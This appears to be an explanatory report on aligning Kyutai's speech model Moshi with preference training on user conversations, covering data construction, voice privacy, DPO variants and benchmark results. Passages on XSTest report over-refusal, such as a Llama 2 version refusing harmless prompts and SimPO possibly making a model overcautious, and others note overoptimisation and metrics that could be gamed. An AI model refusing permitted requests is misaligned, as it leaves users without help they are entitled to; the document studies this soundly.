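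The researchers also banned filler words from the new replies. This keeps the answers clean, but people use sounds like "um" to show that they are still thinking, and Moshi would not learn this from the rewritten examples. The judge could penalise speech at the wrong moment, but none of the seven axes explicitly rewarded a good backchannel, such as a well-timed "mhm" while the user was telling a story.

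Another weakness is that Mistral Large 2 both judged the replies and wrote the corrections. If it was wrong about something, it could flag a correct answer from Moshi and replace it with a wrong one, and its own rating of the improvement would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. The corrections could also pass on its phrasing, although the instruction to make minimal changes limits this for replies that it repaired rather than replaced.

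Like LLM judges, human judges would have their own tastes and blind spots and would need instructions. An LLM judge at least lets developers apply the same written standard to every conversation and change it in one place. If developers learn that cheerful replies irritate people, they can edit the prompt and make new pairs from the same transcripts. They can't learn this from the pairs themselves, because no user has rated them.

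### Deleting the voice or asking permission to keep it

Kyutai warns people who donate voice recordings for its speech synthesisers that a recording can identify them and be used to imitate them. Under its *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, donors decide separately whether Kyutai may train synthesisers on their voice and whether it may publish the recording in an open dataset. Kyutai keeps training recordings for 15 years unless the donor withdraws consent. It promises to remove a voice from the public dataset on request, but it cannot guarantee that people who have already downloaded the recording will stop using it.

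Deleting the user's audio after transcription avoids most of this, because the alignment data then contains no voice that someone could clone or use to recognise the user. Wu and colleagues present resynthesis as a way to respect privacy rules while keeping the words and the timing.

Changing the user's voice does not remove personal details from what they said. If a user mentions her name, employer and diagnosis, all three can appear in the transcript, and the synthesiser will then repeat them in another voice. The recordings of Moshi's speech stay in the data and may contain the same details, for example if Moshi greeted her by name. The researchers asked users not to share personal information, but people forget such requests, especially in a friendly conversation.

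It is also unclear what users had agreed to. For the public Moshi demo, Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* (2024) gave only one purpose for processing users' voices, to provide a recording they could download for 30 days, and did not mention training. Kyutai's *Terms of Use* (2024) required users to be over 16 and to leave personal data out of what they said. Wu and colleagues do not state whether their conversations came from this demo or were subject to these terms, so the documents do not show that Kyutai broke a promise. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* (2026) is more explicit. It requires users' consent for research with conversation transcripts and AI-generated audio. It also allows Kyutai to use voice data to improve its services on the basis of "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that does not require consent but generally gives people a right to object.

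According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the company stores audio from live voice conversations for 30 days and trains on it only if the user has chosen to share it. OpenAI may train on the transcripts when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, which OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says is the default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Someone who has never changed the settings may therefore contribute the words of a spoken conversation but not the sound. Even if a user has opted out, giving a reply a thumbs up or down may release the whole conversation for training.

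OpenAI has described its safeguards in most detail for the safety tests of GPT-Live, which start from recordings that users have shared. Before using a recording, OpenAI checks that the user still permits its use and has not deleted the conversation. It then takes steps to separate the recording from the user's identity and to remove personal information, including names and other details that people mention, which changing the voice would not hide. But this filtering can miss some details, and employees may listen to shared clips to find out where ChatGPT misheard someone.

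In return, OpenAI can learn from details of real recordings that Kyutai discarded, such as accents, background noise and signs of distress in the voice. A recording may also show that the speaker sounds like a child, which OpenAI's testers examined before launch. A developer who has only a transcript and a synthetic adult voice can train a model to react to a child who gives her age, but not to one who only sounds young.

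Separating recordings from users' accounts makes them harder to trace to a person, but it also makes them harder for that person to withdraw. Users can stop sharing at any time, and OpenAI will then no longer train on new clips. However, it may continue to use older clips that it has already separated from their accounts.

Other companies have different defaults. Mistral AI may train on voice messages from its free, Pro and student plans unless the user opts out, according to *Do you use my voice messages to train your models*. Anthropic's method for dictation in the Claude apps is closer to Kyutai's. According to *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, Anthropic deletes the recording after transcription, keeps the text and does not train on the voice. To find out how their speech is used, users have to check the rules for audio and text separately.

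## How is preference training applied to a model with several parallel streams?

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce the preferred reply in a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one, so it requires calculating how likely the model is to produce each reply. This is simple for a text model, because a reply is one sequence of tokens. A reply from Moshi consists of a text stream and eight levels of audio, and the user's audio keeps arriving while Moshi speaks. Wu and colleagues therefore had to decide which of these tokens to include in the calculation.

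### The DPO loss

For each pair, DPO computes the following loss, and training lowers its average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y_w* is the preferred reply (the winner) and *y_l* is the rejected one (the loser). π_θ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. Δ(y), the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

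The function σ turns the gap between winner and loser into a number between 0 and 1. Before the first training step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so the gap is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the gap grows, and a pair with a large gap has little further influence on training. The constant β scales the gap. With a large β, a small change in the probabilities is enough to make a pair's loss low, so the model stays closer to the reference copy.

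The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. There, the model should earn a high reward *r* while staying close to the reference. The ideal model for this purpose is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z(x)*. People's preferences depend on the difference between two rewards, and *Z(x)* is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Only the expression inside σ remains. The model's own probabilities thus do the work of the reward model.

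### The probability of a spoken reply

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) had already used DPO on a model that produces speech, but that model, TWIST, had only one stream. Given the start of a recording, TWIST continues it by predicting speech tokens, without any text. The researchers sampled several continuations of each recording and transcribed them with Whisper. Mistral 7B, a text model, rated the transcripts from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-rated continuations with low-rated or repetitive ones.

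One test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right ending of a spoken story than to an unrelated one. The 7-billion-parameter version of TWIST improved from 75.4 to 83.8 per cent. More data and a further round of training on pairs chosen by stricter standards raised this to 86.8 per cent. The results depended on how the pairs were chosen. When training favoured the continuations whose transcripts were most predictable to a text model, instead of those the text model rated highly, the score of a smaller TWIST fell from 69.7 to 67.7 per cent.

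TWIST's speech tokens come in 500 kinds and mainly carry linguistic content, so a preference about meaning applies to tokens that express meaning. Most of Moshi's audio tokens carry acoustic detail instead. Wu and colleagues began by counting everything that Moshi produces, and wrote the probability of a reply as a text term times an audio term:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(T \mid x, A, A') \cdot \pi(A \mid x, T, A')$$

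*T* is Moshi's text stream, *A* is its audio, and *A′* is the user's audio. The user's audio appears only to the right of the bars, because Moshi needs it as input in every frame, even when the user is silent, but does not have to predict it.

Taken literally, this equation is wrong, because the chain rule of probability lets only one of the two terms depend on the other stream. If the text term could depend on all the audio, Moshi would be predicting words from a recording that already contained them.

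The equation does make sense one frame at a time. At each frame, Moshi chooses a text token based on everything in the earlier frames, and then chooses the audio tokens based on the same history and the new text token. Leaving aside the one-frame delay of the acoustic tokens, the probability of the reply is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(T_t \mid \text{earlier frames}) \cdot \prod_t p(A_t \mid T_t, \text{earlier frames})$$

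This is the ordinary chain rule with the text and audio factors grouped separately. Each text factor depends on audio, but only on audio that Moshi and the user have already produced. During training, that earlier audio comes from the preference pair, so Moshi doesn't need to generate anything.

The logarithm turns the products into sums, which have many more audio terms than text terms. A four-second reply has 50 text tokens and 400 audio tokens. When Wu and colleagues counted both in early experiments, training was unstable and the results were poor. They suggest this happened because they had chosen the preferred replies for content and timing, and those replies did not necessarily sound better.

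The way the pairs were built may have made this worse. When Mistral Large 2 had written a new reply, the preferred audio came from a synthesiser and the rejected audio from Moshi. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that the learning signal is clearer when two replies differ in fewer ways. Correcting "17 ounces" to "16 ounces" changes one word in the text stream but can change almost every acoustic token. An audio term could then teach Moshi to imitate small quirks of the synthesiser.

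In theory, Wu and colleagues could have removed the audio by adding up the probabilities of every possible way to speak the text. But eight tokens with 2,048 options each allow 2⁸⁸ combinations in a single frame, so this is impossible in practice. They kept the text term and dropped the audio term:

$$\pi^T(y \mid x) = \pi(T \mid x, A, A')$$

Training on text alone can still change when Moshi speaks, because a reply that starts later has padding tokens where one that starts earlier has words.

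*NaturalFlow* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) also relies on this property and applies DPO only to the text stream. It trains Hibiki, a model that has a similar text stream and translates French speech into English as it arrives, to leave fewer pauses in its translations. On recordings from the European Parliament, silence fell from 12 to 10 per cent of the translated speech, but translation quality also fell, from 19.2 to 17.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

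### Dividing by length

Wu and colleagues made one more change. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so a long reply can build up a large log-ratio from very small changes per token. DPO-LN divides each log-ratio by the length of the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}^T_{\text{DPO-LN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta^T(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta^T(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

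Here Δᵀ is the log-ratio for the text stream alone, and |y| is the length of the reply.

Suppose the user with the dead phone has just said "wait, I tried that". The preferred reply is "Then leave it on the charger for half an hour and try again", which takes 4 seconds, or 50 text tokens. The rejected reply is "Hold the button", which takes 0.8 seconds, or 10 text tokens. The table shows the loss for this pair at two possible points in training, with β at 0.3. All the numbers are invented, and the token counts include padding.

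| | Both replies gain 0.1 per token | Winner gains 0.1 per token, loser loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's log-ratio | 50 × 0.1 = 5.0 | 50 × 0.1 = 5.0 |
| Loser's log-ratio | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 10 × −0.1 = −1.0 |
| Gap in DPO | 0.3 × (5.0 − 1.0) = 1.2 | 0.3 × (5.0 + 1.0) = 1.8 |
| Loss in DPO | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Gap in DPO-LN | 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0 | 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.06 |
| Loss in DPO-LN | 0.69 | 0.66 |

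In the middle column, the tokens of both replies have gained equally, so the model has not learned to favour the winner. The plain DPO loss has still fallen by more than half because the winner is five times as long, while the DPO-LN loss hasn't changed. In the right-hand column, the model has started to tell the replies apart. Plain DPO now has little loss left to train on, while DPO-LN still has almost all of its loss and continues to train the model on the pair.

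Normalisation therefore also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. Dividing by 50 turns a β of 0.3 into 0.006 per token, so the model can move much further before the loss on a preference pair levels off. This makes DPO and DPO-LN harder to compare at similar values of β.

### Which streams and which algorithm

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of treating the audio, all with DPO-LN, on spoken question answering and safety. The question-answering score is the average accuracy on three question sets, and the safety score is the average of two tests. They computed both scores from transcripts of Moshi's spoken answers.

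| What the loss includes | Question answering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Text only | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| Text and audio, added before σ | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Text and audio, as two separate losses | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| Text, plus cross-entropy on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Adding preferences over audio erased the gains and left Moshi slightly worse than before training. In the last row, Moshi was trained with cross-entropy to imitate the audio, without comparing it with a rejected version. This gave the best safety score but the worst question-answering score. The researchers scored transcripts, so the table doesn't show whether any version sounded better or worse.

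A separate check suggests that Moshi's speech still matched its text after training on text alone. The word error rate between the text stream and a transcript of the speech fell slightly after alignment, from 5.70 to 4.89 per cent.

They also compared DPO-LN with three other algorithms. *SimPO* (2024) presents a method that needs no reference model. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, SimPO scores a reply by dividing its log-probability by its length and multiplying by β, and the preferred reply must outscore the rejected one by at least a fixed margin.

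APO-Zero addresses a different weakness of preference pairs, which show that one reply is better than another but not whether it is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* gives the example of winners that deserve 8 out of 10 and losers that deserve 6. A model that already writes replies worth 9 would get worse by imitating those winners. DPO doesn't control whether the winner becomes more likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser and can fall even if both become less likely. APO-Zero instead trains the model to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely. That should suit Kyutai's data if the corrections by Mistral Large 2 are usually better than what Moshi would have said.

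| Algorithm | Question answering | Safety | Replay length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| DPO | 36.2 | 75.4 | 24.1 |
| DPO-LN | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 73.1 | 41.9 |
| APO-Zero | 39.0 | 77.9 | 54.1 |

DPO-LN and APO-Zero are practically tied, and Wu and colleagues chose DPO-LN because it made Moshi slightly less talkative. SimPO gained less on safety. It did well on ALERT, which consists of harmful requests, but its score fell from 61.8 to 60.4 on XSTest, which also includes harmless requests that only sound dangerous. This pattern is consistent with the model becoming too cautious, but the two scores alone cannot confirm it.

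People usually normalise by length to stop a model from becoming long-winded. Surprisingly, length-normalised DPO more than doubled the replay length here, while plain DPO hardly changed it. The normalised version's looser tie to the reference model may explain the difference. Plain DPO also left question answering almost unchanged, as one would expect if it had barely changed Moshi.

The experiments with β support the same conclusion. As Wu and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 2.0 in DPO-LN, replay length fell from 54.1 to 34.5 words, so keeping Moshi closer to the reference model made it talk less. The question-answering score was highest at 0.3, at 39.2, and fell to 38.2 at 2.0. Safety scores varied between 77.8 and 79.3 without a clear trend. The lowest β they tried was 0.1, far above the 0.006 per token in the phone example, so plain DPO might have done better than it does in the table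 if they had used a much smaller β.

### Stopping early

More training did not always help. Some runs performed best after about 30 per cent of the first pass over the data, or roughly 28,000 pairs of the final mix. After that, the model kept fitting the pairs but did worse on the tests, which is called overoptimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open whether the method suffers from this problem, but noted a slight fall in performance in one experiment that might be an example.

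Some versions of Moshi scored well on the tests but made noises when they should have been silent. Wu and colleagues therefore also talked to the models before choosing one, mostly to find faults that didn't show up in the scores.

Lee and colleagues tried to prevent overoptimisation through their choice of preference pairs. They had Hibiki translate each recording 32 times and sorted the translations into five groups by how much silence they contained. They took the winners from the group with the second-least silence and put the group with the least among the losers, because they expected that a model trained to prefer the least silent translations would fill every gap and lose the meaning. Each winner also had to be clearly more accurate than its paired loser. Translation quality still fell on the parliamentary recordings.

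### Imitation for the voice, preferences for the words

Kyutai's method leaves the sound of Moshi's voice out of the training signal, which is a sensible way to avoid damaging the voice but cannot improve it. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to improve words and voice together in two speech-to-speech models. VITA-Audio alternates text and speech tokens in one sequence, while KimiAudio produces them in parallel.

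To find out why preferences over speech tokens cause trouble, the researchers first calculated separately how the text tokens and the speech tokens would change the model's weights at each training step. On average, the two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, and the text tokens produced a much larger change. The speech tokens received a weak and erratic signal. A single judgement covers the whole reply, so every speech token gets the same credit or blame, even though most had nothing to do with the judgement.

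The judgements about sound were also unreliable. Chen and colleagues sampled about eight spoken answers to each of 40 prompts and had both people and AI judges rate them. They measured how well each AI judge's ranking of the answers to a prompt matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as the judge in training, scored 0.50 on meaning but only 0.15 on sound for VITA-Audio's answers, and 0.58 and 0.29 for KimiAudio's. The answers to a prompt also varied less in sound than in meaning, which gave judges less to compare.

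Their solution combines two kinds of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}$$

The SFT term trains the model to imitate example replies, including their speech tokens, which keeps the voice stable. GRPO is an online method in which the model produces several replies to a prompt and learns from how each one scores against the others. The *(T)* means that GRPO is applied only to the text tokens.

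The weight λ changes during training. At each step the model produces four replies, which the judge scores from 1 to 5. If even the best reply is poor, or if all four score about the same, there is little to learn from comparing them, so λ falls and imitation gets more of the weight. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, allow a λ of at most 0.25. Imitation always keeps at least a fifth of the weight, and averaging λ over many steps prevents sudden changes.

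The table shows their results for VITA-Audio on OpenAudioBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and VStyle, which tests expressive speech.

| Training | OpenAudioBench | VStyle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| Imitation only | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
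| Imitation plus GRPO on text tokens, with changing λ | 57.6 | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens severely damaged both knowledge and expression, and it also harmed KimiAudio, whose VStyle score fell from 2.56 to 1.70. Both replies in each pair came from the model itself in these experiments, so a difference between synthesised and original audio can't fully explain the problems with audio preferences, although it may have contributed to Kyutai's problems.

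Restricting DPO to text prevented most of the damage but did not improve the model much. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, VITA-Audio's score even fell from 94.1 to 71.3, whereas Moshi became safer. The data may be responsible. Chen and colleagues chose their DPO pairs by a score that weighted meaning and sound equally, so the model's text training relied partly on the unreliable judgements about sound. Very few of their training examples dealt with safety.

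The full method did best. In blind comparisons of 80 pairs of answers, people preferred it in 68.8 per cent of cases and the original VITA-Audio in 17.5 per cent. Restricting GRPO to text tokens was essential. When it was applied to all tokens, with the same changing λ, the average on four reasoning tests fell from 55.2 to 48.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge of sound might change this result.

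### Separate pairs for the voice

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on preferences about both sound and words, but keeps the two kinds of preference separate. The model is turn-based. It transcribes the user, writes its reply as text, and then speaks it. Because the text comes before the speech, the probability of a reply is the probability of the text multiplied by the probability of the speech given that text.

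The 165,700 preference pairs were built from recordings of American telephone calls and were of four kinds. For about 51,000 of them, a text model judged which written reply was more coherent and relevant, and DPO counted only the text. In the other pairs, both replies had the same words, but one sounded more natural, was easier to transcribe or was closer in emotional tone to the human speaker. For these, DPO counted only the speech, so a preference about sound could not change what the model said.

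Training on one kind of preference pair improved the quality that those pairs targeted. Naturalness rose from 2.16 to 3.06 on UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how people would rate the audio, and pairs about clarity reduced the word error rate from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent. The different kinds of pair conflicted when combined. A model trained on all four kept most of the gain in naturalness, but its emotional tone matched the human speakers less well than before training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the text judge favoured safe, generic replies. For example, one trained model answered a story about a sandwich with "Yeah, I know, I know."

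These results are also less certain than they look. UTMOS was used both to choose the training pairs for naturalness and to measure the improvement, so the model may have learned to raise its UTMOS score without sounding more natural. No human listeners rated the replies, and each result comes from a single training run.

Arora and colleagues also applied preference training to a full-duplex model that works in blocks of two seconds. It has to start speaking before the reply is complete, but a judge can hardly rate half a sentence. They therefore judged whole replies and added up the log-probabilities of the blocks:

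$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x, \text{earlier blocks})$$

If a six-second reply has three blocks with log-probabilities of −40, −35 and −25, their total of −100 goes into the DPO loss, so one judgement affects all three blocks. Wu and colleagues sum over Moshi's frames in the same way, but those frames are shorter than these blocks. However, Arora and colleagues don't divide the total by length, so long replies can dominate, as they do in plain DPO. The text judge's score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00 out of 10, though the replies became more similar to what the human speakers had said.

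### Where the methods agree

All three groups apply preferences about content to text tokens only. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that including speech tokens made their models worse. Arora and colleagues also tried applying them to text and speech together and saw no benefit. Because the models combine text and speech in quite different ways, the agreement between these results is more convincing than any of the experiments alone.

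The studies differ in how they handle the voice. Imitating audio lowered Moshi's question-answering score, brought Arora and colleagues no improvement, and was a necessary part of the method that worked best for Chen and colleagues. These findings are not directly comparable, because the models imitated different recordings and only Chen and colleagues tested a wide range of expressive speech. Arora and colleagues' results with separate pairs suggest that training on preferences about sound can work if the words are identical, but the group tested the resulting voice only in its turn-based model.

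Both papers apply the loss only to text, but this choice affects each model differently. In Moshi, a loss on text can also teach the model to wait. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues measured when their models started or stopped speaking, so their results support restricting the loss to text for improving what a model says, but not when it speaks.

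## What did training on user conversations change in Moshi?

After training on the final mix of 93,490 preference pairs, Moshi answered more questions correctly, handled harmful requests better, and talked much more. Wu and colleagues call the model Moshi-Instruct before this training and Moshi-Aligned after it. All scores in the table except replay length are percentages.

| Test | Moshi-Instruct | Moshi-Aligned |
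|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama Questions | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| **Question answering, average** | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| ALERT | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| XSTest | 61.8 | 70.4 |
| **Safety, average** | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| Replay length (words) | 20.8 | 51.4 |

In the first three tests, Moshi hears a factual question and answers aloud. Moshi-Aligned answers about three more questions per hundred correctly than Moshi, but still gets three in five wrong. For comparison, Wu and colleagues list a 9-billion-parameter model by Zeng and colleagues that averages 45.3 when it answers in text but only 31.0 in speech, a drop much larger than Moshi's gain from alignment.

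Users had talked to Moshi about whatever they liked, so few of the pairs can have contained the facts needed for these tests. Moshi more likely learned to use its existing knowledge better, for example by giving an answer where it would previously have said nothing.

### Refusing the burglar but not the gamer

Wu and colleagues illustrate the change in safety with a user who asks for the best way to break into someone's house and says they are trying to steal something. Moshi-Instruct replied that it wasn't sure what the user was stealing but offered "tips on breaking into a house". Moshi-Aligned declined to help with anything "unethical, illegal, or bad" and asked if the user had a different question. Both replies began within a twentieth of a second of the user's last word and lasted about nine seconds, so they differed only in content.

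ALERT consists of harmful requests like this one. WildGuard, a separate text model, classified each transcribed reply as a refusal or compliance. Moshi-Aligned scored 15 per cent higher than Moshi-Instruct on theft, 17 per cent higher on suicide and 24 per cent higher on kidnapping, but 1 per cent lower in the general drugs category. It scored only about 0.6 out of 1 there and on cannabis, compared with 0.8 or more in every other category.

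The researchers also used XSTest because a model could get a perfect score on ALERT by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or steal a car in a video game. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which change the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that reacts to the word "steal" alone would refuse safe prompts as well as unsafe ones.

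The text models that Röttger and colleagues tested show why both halves are necessary. One version of Llama 2 flatly refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. A model from Mistral AI refused almost none of them but complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

If every prompt counts equally, a model that always complies would score 55.6 per cent on XSTest, and one that always refuses would score 44.4 per cent. The model that always refuses would also score 100 per cent on ALERT, giving it a safety average of 72.2. That is higher than Moshi-Instruct's 70.9, so a rise in the average does not by itself show better judgement about which prompts to refuse.

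The rise on XSTest, about 39 of the 450 prompts, is more informative. Refusing more safe and unsafe prompts at the same rate would have lowered the score, because there are more safe ones, so Moshi must have become better at telling them apart. But Wu and colleagues don't report results for safe and unsafe prompts separately. Moshi-Aligned may refuse many more unsafe requests and also a few more harmless ones, which users would notice. Röttger and colleagues also count any direct attempt to answer a safe prompt as compliance, even if the answer is wrong, so a high score doesn't mean the answers were useful.

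### Which pairs made the difference

Wu and colleagues also trained separate versions of Moshi on each kind of preference pair.

| Problem with the rejected reply | Pairs | Question answering | ALERT | XSTest | Safety average | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
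| User cut off | 16,177 | 37.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| No timely answer | 72,223 | 39.4 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Either timing problem | 88,400 | 39.6 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All kinds, unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| All kinds, overlapping contexts | 269,787 | 39.0 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

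Training only on the pairs in which Moshi had failed to answer produced nearly the whole gain. It gave a slightly higher question-answering score than the final mix and raised the safety score by 6.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the mix. This seems surprising because these pairs were meant to correct timing, and none of them replaces a false statement or a harmful reply with a better one.

Timing pairs correct mistakes in when Moshi speaks, but they also teach content, because the preferred continuation is a complete answer written by the judge, Mistral Large 2. Training on each pair therefore makes a well-written answer more likely and a run of padding tokens less likely. If a user had asked for something dangerous and Moshi had said nothing, the preferred continuation would normally be a polite refusal.

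Training on the content-only pairs raised Moshi's question answering score by only 0.6 points and lowered its XSTest score from 61.8 to 55.4, almost exactly what a model that always complies would score. Its ALERT score barely changed, however, so it was not simply complying with everything and must have made mistakes on both halves of XSTest. Wu and colleagues also noticed that this version handled user silence less well and occasionally made noises.

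One possible reason is that there were fewer than half as many content-only pairs as silence pairs. Another is that a minimal correction has a narrow effect. Changing "17 ounces" to "16 ounces" corrects a fact about ounces, but it may not help Moshi answer a question about geography. Training on the silence pairs encourages Moshi to answer when asked, which is useful for every question in the tests. The judge had also marked Moshi down for refusing too often, so some content pairs may have made it more willing to comply with requests it should have refused.

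Wu and colleagues conclude that, in these datasets, including timing problems leads to larger gains than correcting content alone. This doesn't show that learning when to speak made Moshi more accurate or safer, because the sets differ in size as well as in what they contrast. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of pairs. It could also include silence pairs in which the preferred answer is one of Moshi's own late replies, moved to the right time, to show how much the judge's writing contributed.

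Adding data did not help much either. Taking more than one pair from the same conversation enlarged the training set by three-quarters, but question answering fell by 0.8 points and safety rose by only 0.2. Differences this small may well be due to chance, because the researchers report a single score for each version. The final mix's main advantage is that it cut replay length from 81.2 words to 51.4 while lowering the question-answering score by 0.6 points.

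### A more talkative model

Even so, Moshi-Aligned's replay length is two and a half times that of Moshi-Instruct. Replay length counts words up to a fixed amount of padding, so it can rise when answers are longer, speech is faster or there are fewer pauses between words. Wu and colleagues treat it as a sign of both length and speed. Longer or faster answers may not suit someone like the user with the dead phone, who has to carry out each step as she hears it.

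Part of the improvement in question answering may depend on this talkativeness. The two versions in the table with replay lengths of about 26 words gained only about one point, while those above 50 words gained about three. Plain DPO hardly changed replay length or question answering. A model that starts talking more readily and says more has more chances to give the right answer. The safety gain depends less on length, since plain DPO achieved about two-thirds of it.

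For conversations with people, Wu and colleagues countered the talkativeness with a padding multiplier, which presumably makes a padding token more likely when Moshi chooses its next text token. They set it to 2 for Moshi-Aligned after testing it in conversation. The multiplier is convenient because a developer can change it without retraining, but it is crude. Making silence more likely should help when the user has only paused, but it could also make Moshi slower to respond when the user is waiting for an answer, which is the fault the silence pairs were meant to correct.

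### A second voice

To test whether the training data could be reused for other models, Wu and colleagues trained Moshika, a publicly released version of Moshi with a different female voice, on the same pairs. These pairs contained mistakes that Moshika had not made and recordings of Moshi in a different voice.

| | Question answering | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second voice, before | 37.2 | 66.2 | 19.3 |
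| Second voice, after | 38.2 | 77.2 | 91.3 |

With the second voice, safety rose by 11.0 points. This was more than with the original voice, but the second voice started from a lower score, and the two aligned models finished within a point of each other. Question answering rose by only 1.0 on average and fell from 62.3 to 60.3 on Llama Questions. Replay length grew almost fivefold, so saying more does not guarantee more correct answers. For use in conversation, the researchers gave this version a stronger padding multiplier of 2.6.

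Moshi's speech became less faithful to its text stream. The word error rate between the text and a transcript of the audio rose from 3.78 to 5.88 per cent, whereas it had fallen slightly with the original voice. Wu and colleagues suspect that the mismatched voice in the training conversations caused the increase. The model predicts its text from a history that includes audio, and here that history contained someone else's voice instead of the model's own.

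In early experiments, training could fail altogether if the new voice was very different. Safety training seems to carry over to a similar voice much better than training on how much to talk. A developer who wants to change the voice would probably first have to regenerate Moshi's side of the recordings from the transcripts, which still exist.

### What readers of the conversations thought

The benchmarks mostly consist of one request and one reply. To test Moshi-Aligned over several turns, Wu and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers from the United States, Europe and Asia to talk to both models, and collected four hours of conversation with each. The speakers received a broad topic, such as asking for a book or film recommendation, and decided the rest themselves. Some topics were deliberately unsafe, and if the model refused, the speakers could try to persuade it to comply.

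A separate group of annotators then read the transcripts and rated each conversation from 0 to 4 on three scales:

- Coherence and flow covers whether the replies make sense from one turn to the next and whether the exchange runs smoothly, with few interruptions.
- Engagement covers whether the model takes an active part. The top score requires clarifying questions, thoughtful replies, and empathy or enthusiasm.
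- Relevance and helpfulness covers whether the replies meet the user's request. An appropriate refusal counts as a good answer.

The researchers adjusted the ratings for how strict each annotator was. They then drew 99 conversations per model, repeated the draw three times, and grouped the conversations by length (around 30, 90 and 120 seconds).

In conversations of about 30 seconds, Moshi-Aligned did better on all three scales: engagement, coherence and relevance. In longer conversations, it stayed ahead on engagement, but its results on coherence and relevance were mixed. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the training data, which mostly consists of corrections to the first bad reply in a conversation and so includes little context. They write in their summary for general readers that the improvements extend to "overall conversation quality", a claim that fits the short conversations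 better than the long ones.

The published conversation about Australia shows how a model can be engaging without being very helpful. The user, who has said she is nervous, explains that she has never travelled abroad, and Moshi-Aligned replies "That's great". When she asks for help, Moshi starts asking what she plans to do there half a second before she finishes, so she has to repeat her request. Moshi then promises "information and resources" for five seconds before asking which cities she wants to visit. She answers that she knows nothing about the country. A reader using the engagement scale could credit Moshi for its questions and friendly tone, but after 40 seconds the user has received no advice.

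The engagement result also needs some caution because the judge selected training pairs partly for a "lively and engaging" tone, and annotators then rated liveliness. Their ratings confirm that training moved Moshi in the intended direction, but they don't show whether the people talking to it were happier. Wu and colleagues did not collect ratings from those people, but suggest doing so in future work.

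The annotators also heard no audio. They could read when each turn started and ended, but they could not tell whether the voice sounded rushed or flat, or whether there were noises during the silences. This is a serious gap for a model whose replay length has more than doubled. The study also did not isolate the effect of training, because Moshi-Aligned ran with its padding multiplier and the researchers mention none for Moshi-Instruct. If the groups were about equal in size, each contained only about 33 conversations per model.

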